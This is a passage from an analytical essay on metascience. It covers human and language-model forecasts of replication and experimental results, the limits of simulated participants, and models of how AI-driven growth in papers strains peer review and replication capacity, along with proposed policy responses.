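Together, the two projects covered 3,000 papers, but *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* checks the forecasts against only 37 replications. The markets classified 73% correctly and the discussion groups 68%. Both methods had an AUC of 0.76, meaning that their forecasts would rank a randomly chosen claim that replicated above one that did not about 76% of the time. Zimmer (2026) reports in the *New York Times* that experts were right about three-quarters of the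 time across 132 replications.

SCORE's automated systems did worse. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them, including a prediction market in which all the traders were bots. The systems matched human opinions to a modest extent but could not separate the claims that replicated from those that did not.

The Center for Open Science then ran a public competition with three rounds. It judged forecasts by their Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the result, with the result counted as 1 if the claim replicated and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who knows nothing can score 0.25 by saying 50% every time.

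| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims tested | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Teams that beat 0.25 | 0 of 10 | 15 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Replication rate of the top-rated fifth of claims | 4 points above the bottom fifth | 78% | 61% |
| Replication rate of the bottom-rated fifth | | 33% | 29% |

The claims in the first two rounds came from SCORE, and teams in the second round could train their systems on the results of the first. The claims in the third round came from a different project, on health behaviour. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* suggests that teams may have expected too many successes, because the replication rate fell from 55% to 46%. The systems may also have learned patterns specific to SCORE, although 41 claims are too few to be sure.

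According to the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results*, the organisers want scores consistently below 0.20 before anyone relies on automated forecasts. To reach 0.20, a forecaster whose probabilities were accurate would have to give a typical claim either a 72% or higher chance of replicating, or a 28% or lower chance (both figures are approximate). In the second round, most forecasts for claims that replicated still overlapped with those for claims that failed to replicate.

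### Predicting the results of experiments

Language models have been better at predicting the results of experiments than the results of replications. For a 2024 working paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. In a typical one, some people read a persuasive message, others do not, and everyone answers the same questions. The researchers gave GPT-4 descriptions of imaginary participants, asked how each would answer, and used the difference between the groups' answers as the predicted effect.

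Across 476 effects, the correlation between GPT-4's predictions and the actual results was 0.85. Its training data might have included some of the experiments, but the correlation was 0.90 for studies that were unpublished when that data ended, so memorization is an unlikely explanation.

Predictions can correlate highly with true effects and still get their sizes wrong. A model that doubled every effect would have a perfect correlation. GPT-4 overestimated effects by a factor of about two, according to Bickley, an economist who discussed the version of the paper published in *Nature* in July 2026. Suppose a model predicts that tutoring will raise scores by 0.4 standard deviations when the true effect is 0.2. A researcher who trusted the prediction would recruit 100 pupils per group instead of 400, and would have only a 29% chance of detecting the benefit.

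The *Nature* version, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (2026), also covers 15 megastudies, which each test many treatments at once. Correlations were lower for these 606 effects, but about as high as those of pooled expert forecasts. In a megastudy, a forecaster often has to rank several messages that all aim to change the same behaviour, which is harder than telling a strong message from an irrelevant one. For the survey experiments, combining human and AI forecasts worked better than using either alone.

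Models also have trouble when an effect depends on circumstances. *The AI interviewer* describes a study by Cui and co-authors that used GPT-4 to repeat 154 psychology experiments. GPT-4 recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another. There would be an interaction, for example, if tutoring helped pupils who had missed school but not those who had attended.

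Field experiments, which test people in their ordinary lives, present similar problems. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) correctly predicted the results of about 78% of 276 economics experiments. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) notes that this kind of prediction was weaker on topics such as gender, ethnicity and social norms.

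Training a language model on past experiments can improve its predictions of new ones. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a small open model on answers from 210 experiments with about 400,000 participants. On studies it had not seen, its predicted answers matched the spread of human answers 26% better than before this training, and 13% better than GPT-4o's did. They propose using such models to screen hypotheses before running an experiment.

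### Simulated participants

Some researchers and companies want to go further and replace real participants with simulated ones. They usually judge a simulation by how closely its answers resemble human answers, but a simulation can do well on that test and still get the effect of a treatment wrong. If real pupils average 53 points with tutoring and 50 without, a simulation that gives 55 and 49 is within 2 points for each group but puts the benefit of tutoring at 6 points instead of 3.

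Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, used GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku to simulate all 59,508 participants in a climate experiment across 62 countries. On a 100-point scale, the simulated answers were off by 24 to 26 points on average, only slightly worse than predictions from simple regressions. But the language models' estimates of the treatment effects were off by about 9 points, compared with a little over 4 for the regressions. The regressions had an advantage because they were fitted to human data, and all three language models are small and old.

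When Li and Ji gave the models examples of answers by similar people, the simulated answers became more realistic, but the error in the estimated treatment effect grew in eight of nine comparisons. A researcher without a real experiment to compare against would have chosen the prompt with examples because its answers were more realistic.

The largest errors were for behaviour. Among real participants, belief in climate change had a correlation of only 0.11 with environmental action. In GPT-4o-mini's simulations, the correlation was 0.39 with the basic prompt and 0.75 when the prompt included a psychological theory linking the two. Simulated people seem to act on their beliefs much more consistently than real people do.

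More detail about each person does not solve this. In *Digital twins are funhouse mirrors*, Peng, Brucks and colleagues (2026) built a simulated copy, or digital twin, of each participant from that person's answers to more than 500 questions. In 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, the average correlation between people and their twins was 0.20. The full twins scored 0.748 for accuracy, compared with 0.746 for twins built only from facts such as age, income and political party, and 0.63 for random answers.

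The twins also estimated averages poorly, missing the human average by about 0.35 standard deviations. The researchers calculate that the whole set of twins was therefore about as accurate as a survey of ten people. Adding more twins would not help because they would share the same bias, whereas surveying more people makes an estimate more accurate.

*Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) proposes a safer approach, which is to add simulations to human data. Researchers use a model to predict everyone's answers, ask some real people, and use the gap between the predicted and real answers to correct the estimate. The correction removes the model's bias, but the gain in precision depends on how well the predictions correlate with individuals' answers. If the correlation is r, the variance of the estimate falls by a fraction of at most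 r². At 0.20 that is 4%, so 400 participants would give the same precision as about 417 without the predictions. At 0.70, they would give the same precision as almost 800.

### Why a forecast cannot replace a test

A simulated answer is much like a surrogate endpoint, because it is quick to obtain but useful only if it reliably tracks the outcome that matters. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) develops this comparison mathematically. Simulation works only if the model captures both how people normally behave and how the treatment changes their behaviour. A model with only general knowledge may get both wrong, and one trained on ordinary user data may learn normal behaviour but not the treatment's effect. Researchers need real experiments to check whether the model has captured both.

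The same paper tests for memorisation by measuring how closely the model's output matches the original text. The average overlap was 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. This low overlap is evidence against word-for-word copying, but a model could remember which version of a headline won without being able to reproduce its wording. Testing on unpublished studies, as Hewitt and colleagues did, is a stronger control.

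Even when a model hasn't memorised the result, its forecast rests on what people already knew or believed. A model trained on the cardiology of 1986 would probably have predicted that encainide saved lives, as doctors then believed, and only a trial could show otherwise. If journals have published mostly positive results about tutoring, a model trained on them will tend to predict that tutoring works, and counting its prediction as new evidence would count those results twice.

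In taz's *Kann KI das Verhalten von Menschen vorhersagen?*, the sociologist Josef Brüderl warns that the same loop could occur on a larger scale, with findings from simulated data entering the training data for the next simulations, which would then produce more findings.

Forecasts are still useful for deciding what to test. A school system with ten possible tutoring programmes and money for two trials would do better to test the two with the best forecasts than two chosen at random. It might also spend some of the money on a programme with an uncertain forecast, since that trial would teach it more. But a trial is still far more informative than a forecast. In the third round of the replication competition, being in the top-rated fifth less than doubled a claim's odds of replicating. A significant result from a new study with 80% power multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 16. The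 two figures describe slightly different odds, but the gap is large. *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same conclusion about human forecasts.

### Amodei on the limits of intelligence

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, offered a general account of these delays in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He asks how much faster a field would move with more intelligence, and calls this the marginal return to intelligence, by analogy with the extra output a factory gets from one more worker. He rejects both the view that very capable AI would transform everything at once and the view that slow data and social obstacles would leave it with little to add.

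In "Machines of Loving Grace", Dario Amodei names several limits on how much added intelligence can speed up progress. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, some questions need data that nobody has, and some systems are too complex to predict. Laws and habits also slow progress, and physics makes some things impossible. He thinks intelligence can find ways around many of these limits over time, for example by inventing better measurements. He expects AI to bring 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years.

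His best argument about trials is that many are slow because the drugs barely work. In the earlier heart drug example, investigators needed about 3,300 patients a group to detect a fall in deaths from 10% to 8%. If a better drug cut deaths to 2%, they would need only about 140 a group. Large effects can also show up early, as they did in CAST. AI that designed better treatments would therefore shorten trials without changing how anyone runs them.

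Some readers think Amodei is too cautious. In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter sees no reason for AI to stop at the level of the best human scientists. A far more capable system might understand the body well enough to need fewer experiments, or find a quick measurement that reliably predicts a slow outcome. Amodei argues in a footnote that each gain in intelligence will matter less once other factors limit progress.

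Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the outside world to slow AI down more than Amodei expects. They argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that people, organisations and institutions change slowly, which limits how quickly any technology has an effect. Amodei's argument about large effects is also weaker outside medicine. A chemist can look for a stronger drug, but an economist studying a minimum wage has to measure its effect, however small.

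The disagreement over medicine depends largely on whether AI can find quick measurements that are more reliable than extra heartbeats were. It might well propose some good ones, but as with any surrogate, only long trials could show which ones are good.

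## Whether checking can keep pace with production

Suppose a field publishes 1,000 claims a year. Researchers reproduce 50 of them by rerunning the original analysis and replicate 50 with new data. AI then triples the number of claims and increases reproductions tenfold. Replications stay at 50 because researchers still have to recruit people and wait for results.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
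| Claims published | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Reproduced | 50 (5%) | 500 (17%) |
| Replicated | 50 (5%) | 50 (1.7%) |
| Published without a replication | 950 | 2,950 |

Growth on this scale is possible. Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research*, report that arXiv, which mostly serves physics, mathematics and computer science, received 26.8% more submissions in January–August 2026 than in the same months of 2025. At that rate, submissions would triple in under five years.

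The share of claims reproduced from the original data has more than tripled, while the share replicated with new data has fallen by two-thirds. The fall matters more for judging whether a claim is true, because rerunning an analysis on the same data cannot show that the original sample was a fluke.

To keep the replicated share at 5%, the field would need 100 more replications a year. If they were all online studies like the one costed earlier, with 780 people paid $5 each, paying participants would cost $390,000 a year. A field that publishes 3,000 claims could probably afford that, but it would struggle to pay for 100 more year-long trials of tutoring.

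### Aiming checks at decisions

The example assumes that researchers choose claims to replicate at random. Suppose that doctors, officials and companies act on only 100 of the field's claims each year, and that AI does not change that number. Choosing at random, researchers would check five of those 100 claims before AI and fewer than two afterwards. If they chose all 50 replications from the 100, they would check half of them. Even if they chose only four that way and the other 46 at random, they would still check more than five of the 100 after AI.

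Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026), in *Managing Verification Debt*, recommend this kind of targeting. They compare unchecked AI output to a debt that builds up only when someone uses the output to support another claim or a decision. They propose that before each major decision, a named person either check the claims behind it or openly accept the risk.

It is hard to know in advance which claims people will use. Reinhart and Rogoff's paper on debt was short, and few people would have picked it for an expensive check before politicians began quoting it. If researchers wait to check a claim until a decision is close, they may not finish in time. An education ministry that wanted a replication of the tutoring study would have to wait at least a school year.

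Zong and Zhang (2026), in *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer*, suggest a score for ranking possible checks:

priority ∝ (fit × uncertainty × value × neglect × independence × added evidence) / cost

Fit is how well the checker's skills suit the task, and value is how much it matters whether the claim is true. Independence is lower if the checker and the authors share laboratories, models, code or networks. Zong and Zhang offer the formula only as a starting point, and it could favour cheap checks too strongly. If replicating a tutoring claim costs $200,000 and reproducing a minor claim costs $20, the reproduction scores 100 times higher even when the tutoring claim matters 100 times as much and the other terms are equal. The term for added evidence should correct this, but somebody has to estimate it. A field could avoid the problem by setting aside money for replications.

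### When a large study no longer signals a good one

If research became easier to produce, the amount of reliable knowledge could fall even if the number of researchers stayed the same. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) shows how this could happen in a mathematical model of peer review. Researchers in the model know how good their own work is, but the editor sees only its scope (how ambitious and extensive it is). The editor decides how closely reviewers should examine papers of each scope, and tries to establish as much scientific value as possible in the time reviewers volunteer.

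Scope is informative when it takes a lot of work. A strong researcher has more to gain from an ambitious study, because her claims are more likely to survive review. A weaker researcher will not imitate her as long as:

gain from a strong researcher's review ≤ extra cost of producing the larger study

Suppose the weaker researcher would do up to ten extra days' work for the gain from producing the larger study, but the study would take him 12. He stays with the smaller study, so the editor can tell the two researchers apart. If AI cuts the extra work to three days, he will produce the larger study too. The editor could bring the work back to 12 days by asking for four times as much extra material, but reviewers would then have to read all of it. Achim proves that preserving a fixed gap in this way eventually takes more reviewer time than any finite supply can provide.

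The editor can also make imitation less attractive by scrutinizing strong papers less and weak papers more. But an hour spent on a weak paper usually establishes less, so the same reviewers produce less verified knowledge. Reviewers in the model then volunteer fewer hours, because their willingness to review depends on how much an average hour achieves.

Reviewers' withdrawal makes the loss larger. If the burden of each extra hour of reviewing rises in proportion to the hours already given, their withdrawal multiplies the loss by 2/(2 − ε), where ε is the percentage gain in verified knowledge from 1% more reviewer time. If ε is 0.5, a 3% loss becomes 4%.

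Verified knowledge therefore stops rising beyond some level of technology, and may fall. It levels off if the editor stops trying to distinguish between researchers and treats all papers alike. Under other conditions it keeps falling. If the editor could observe quality directly, making papers easier to produce would never reduce verified knowledge.

The result assumes that AI lets researchers produce studies with less effort but does not make the studies better or reduce the time needed to review them. It also assumes that reviewers care about scientific value and that the editor learns about quality only through scope, though real editors can also look at the data, the methods and the authors' earlier work. Achim does not estimate where the threshold lies, so we can't tell from the model whether any field has crossed it. Even if verified knowledge falls, society could be better off overall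 because researchers would spend less effort producing papers.

Evidence that reviewers are withdrawing is mixed. Achim cites figures from a large submission system, where reviewers accepted 43% of invitations in 2018 and 22% in 2024. But the number of invitations more than doubled, so the number of reviews they agreed to do probably did not fall, although editors had more work to do to find each reviewer.

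Achim also considers better checking and better screening. Better checking, such as software that reruns code, lets reviewers examine the same paper in less time. Better screening gives the editor another way to recognise good work, so she relies less on scope. Either would raise verified knowledge or leave it unchanged at any given cost of production, and reviewers would offer at least as much time. The model does not show whether these improvements will come fast enough to offset cheaper production. Screening also has to use a signal that authors cannot manipulate, which rules out polished writing.

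### How overloaded review attracts more papers

Peer review can also deteriorate through the number of submissions. Bergstrom and Gross (2026), in *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review*, model an elite journal with room for a fixed share of a field's papers. Authors have a rough idea of how good their papers are, and they submit when:

value of publication × chance of acceptance > cost of submitting

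The cost of submitting includes the delay before a rejected paper can appear elsewhere. If publication is worth five times that cost, an author will submit any paper with more than a 20% chance of acceptance. Noisy reviews give weak papers a better chance, so more authors submit them. The table applies the model's equations to a journal with room for 20% of papers. In the first row, the errors that authors and reviewers make in judging papers are about as large as the real differences in quality.

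| | Lowest chance worth trying | Share of papers submitted |
|---|---|---|
| Publication worth 5 times the cost | 20% | 55% |
| Same value, reviews twice as noisy | 20% | 66% |
| Publication worth 10 times the cost | 10% | 74% |
| Worth 10 times the cost, reviews twice as noisy | 10% | 90% |

More submissions and noisier reviews can reinforce each other. When more papers arrive, editors have to use less suitable reviewers or ask their best ones to do more. Reviews then become noisier, which encourages still more submissions. Bergstrom and Gross attribute the pressure mainly to bigger career rewards for elite publication and a growing number of journals. AI could have a similar effect by making submissions easier to prepare, although it does not shorten the wait for a rejection.

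When there are several elite journals, an author rejected by one can try another, where new reviewers assess the paper from scratch. In the extreme case, authors know exactly how good their papers are and can resubmit without limit. Only the best authors then submit, and they keep trying until a journal accepts them, so the only effect of reviewing is to discourage everyone else from submitting.

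*Science Utopia?* (2026) simulates an academic community with language models and also finds that resubmission matters a lot. With both resubmission and a growing population, resubmitted papers made up 61% of submissions by the tenth year. Population growth alone barely changed the number of reviews per active reviewer. The 61% depends on how the simulated researchers behave, so it is not a forecast. Real growth may be harder to absorb if it comes from people who submit many papers and review none.

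Editors can protect reviewers by rejecting weak papers themselves. In Bergstrom and Gross's model, this helps authors, readers and reviewers when there is one journal and its editor is a reasonably good judge. When journals share reviewers, a journal that requests an extra review gets the full benefit, but the reviewer's fatigue affects the other journals too. Bergstrom and Gross therefore expect journals to send out too many papers for review. If AI also makes weak papers look more like strong ones, as in Achim's model, editors will find it harder to tell which papers to reject.

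### The case for automatic reproduction

Brodeur and Barbarioli's *The Replication Engine* proposes software that would check every computational paper at submission. One AI agent would extract the results, and a second would run the paper's code to see whether it produced them. A third would look for coding errors and irregular data, and a fourth would try other reasonable analyses. Each part of the analysis would get a green, amber or red badge. Editors and authors could act on the badges before publication, and readers would see them afterwards.

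They propose a three-year, $10 million pilot that would start with 2,500 papers from 50 journals and reach 15,000 papers by the end. It would cost about $670 per paper, more than the $365 estimated earlier for a human reproduction in economics, but its budget also pays for building the system. If the software worked, later checks could be much cheaper. Brodeur and Barbarioli say researchers publish three million papers each year, and people could not check most of them.

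The best argument for using AI agents to check papers is that they could do it at submission. An agent that read Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet formulas at that stage might have noticed the missing countries before any politician quoted the figures. Authors would also find it easier to answer questions while they still remembered the work.

Checking every submission might help most by making authors supply their data and code, which others could also use to examine the paper later. Miske and colleagues found data for only 24% of the social science papers they sampled. No single publisher has much reason to pay for the system, because the benefits go to the whole field, so Brodeur and Barbarioli ask the US government to fund the pilot.

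Even if the agents make few mistakes, readers could take a green badge to mean that a claim is true, when it means only that the code and analysis passed the checks. Authors could also run similar agents before submitting and keep changing the analysis until every badge turned green. That would remove some honest mistakes but could also hide selective reporting.

### The case that AI slows science

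Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI could slow science while increasing the number of papers. Researchers already publish far more than they did a few decades ago, without a matching rise in progress. If the constraint is how fast people can test, understand and build on new ideas, more papers will not help. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to adding lanes to a road when a tollbooth is causing the queue.

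AI could even lengthen the queue of research waiting to be checked. Researchers have to read more to find the useful papers, and they may use AI methods they do not understand well enough to spot errors. A model that predicts well can also make a poor theory seem adequate and delay the search for a better one.

Recent events in mathematics support part of this argument. Celik and Al-Hashimi describe how OpenAI released more than 700 AI-generated manuscripts while mathematicians were still working through a long manuscript it had released a month earlier. Some manuscripts in the collection were later revised or withdrawn. After software has checked a proof, people still have to work out what it contributes. Economists and doctors have the same work to do, and they usually need new data as well.

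Both arguments could be right about their evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor's view is compatible with a tool that finds coding errors, and Brodeur and Barbarioli expect people to carry out deeper replications. The two pairs disagree about what holds science back. Brodeur and Barbarioli emphasise false leads that faster checks could remove, while Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise the limited capacity to absorb and test ideas.

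The SCORE results suggest that automatic reproduction would remove only some of the false leads. About 74% of the tested papers reproduced at least approximately when their analyses were rerun, but only 49% replicated with new data. The two figures come from different sets of papers, but evidently many findings that reproduce do not replicate. Checking code would still be worthwhile, because Brodeur's institute found coding errors in about a quarter of the studies it examined.

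A pilot could test how well badges predict replication by trying to replicate a random sample of papers with green badges and another of papers with red badges. If 65% of the green papers and 50% of the red ones would replicate, researchers would need about 175 papers in each group to detect the difference reliably. The total of about 350 is more than twice the number of papers SCORE replicated.

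### What the responses cost honest researchers

Journals and research organisations can respond before this dispute is settled. In *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 230 publications and institutional records and concluded that safeguards tend to move work and risk from one group to another. They also warned that adopting a policy does not show that it deters misuse or shares the burden fairly.

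*Journal of Global Health's Guidelines for Reporting Analyses of Big Data Repositories* (Rudan, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets out five declarations that authors must make when they analyse open datasets. They must list each co-author's papers from such datasets over the previous three years, explain what is original in the new paper, cite other studies that address the same question with the same data, explain how they allowed for multiple tests, and say how they used chatbots.

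An honest author can do this fairly quickly, and the search may show that somebody has already written the paper, but a paper mill can lie on the form. Stricter limits would do the most harm to researchers in poorer countries, who often cannot afford to collect their own data. Rudan and colleagues warn editors against suspecting a submission because of where it comes from.

**Penalties on preprint servers.** A server such as arXiv can penalise authors who post AI output without checking it. How much this harms honest researchers depends on what evidence the server requires. An invented reference is easy to confirm, but AI-written text may only mean that an author had help with English. Even a penalty for invented references could punish co-authors who trusted a colleague to check the bibliography, so authors need a way to appeal.

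**Submission fees.** In a census that Achim cites, 22.6% of 500 economics journals charged a submission fee, and the median fee was $143. A fee discourages careless submissions, but it also favours authors whose universities pay. In Achim's model, a flat fee does not restore the signal, because it adds the same amount to the cost of small and large studies. A fee that rises with a study's scope can restore it, but it makes ambitious studies more expensive to submit. Bergstrom and Gross add that a journal may lose its best authors to cheaper competitors if it raises its fees and others don't.

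A cap on submissions would directly affect few people. Nee and colleagues found that 3.8% of authors in mathematics posted at least five papers in the first eight months of 2026, up from about 2.5%. But some of those authors supervise many students or belong to large teams, and a student could be unable to submit a paper because a supervisor had reached the limit. A paper mill could also avoid the cap by spreading its papers across more names.

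*Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) proposes that peers sort short summaries of papers before journals commission full reviews. Each summary would go to 20 people, and each person would sort ten summaries in an hour, so this stage would take about two hours of labour per paper. In the model, even if the sorting were three times as noisy as a full review, the system would accept about 86% of papers ranked between the top 3% and the top 10%. Nobody has measured how noisy the sorting would be in practice, and peers might mark down their competitors' work.

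*Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?* (2026) models a lottery that removes some papers before review. If a lighter workload makes reviewers much more accurate, the better decisions can outweigh the random loss of good papers. Authors whose papers are removed still lose out, however careful their work was.

For a Registered Report, reviewers assess the question and methods before researchers collect data, and the journal agrees to publish the result whether or not it is positive. This removes much of the reward for p-hacking. Researchers have to wait for approval before they start, which may be difficult for a doctoral student with three years of funding, and reviewers have to read the work twice. Like preregistration, the format offers less protection with public datasets, which the researchers may already have analysed.

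Bergstrom and Gross argue that journals could break the cycle of overload by paying for more good reviewers. In recent experiments, small payments have sped up reviews, at least in the short run. But some volunteers might do less if they thought the fee undervalued their work, and Achim points out that paying by the hour or per report does not reward care. Reproducing all 3,000 claims in the invented field, at $365 each, would also cost about $1.1 million a year. If authors paid, a well-funded laboratory could easily afford the charge, but a researcher without a grant might be unable to publish.

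Researchers often test a proof, run code or find a flaw while reading a paper, but tell nobody outside their group. Zong and Zhang propose recording these checks publicly and linking each one to the exact claim and version of the paper. Their eight-level scale runs from a note on relevance, through reproduction and replication, to successful use in later work. A reader could then see, for example, that five people had summarised a paper but nobody had replicated it. Checkers would record their judgement before seeing anyone else's, so that early opinions did not sway later ones.

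Keeping these records takes time, and a junior researcher who criticises a powerful colleague could suffer for it. Zong and Zhang propose letting checkers use a pseudonym in public while a central body confirms their identity in private. They would also give checkers citable credit, which could reward useful work that universities now mostly ignore. But if universities counted the entries without judging their quality, researchers would have a reason to produce shallow checks in bulk, and AI could help them.
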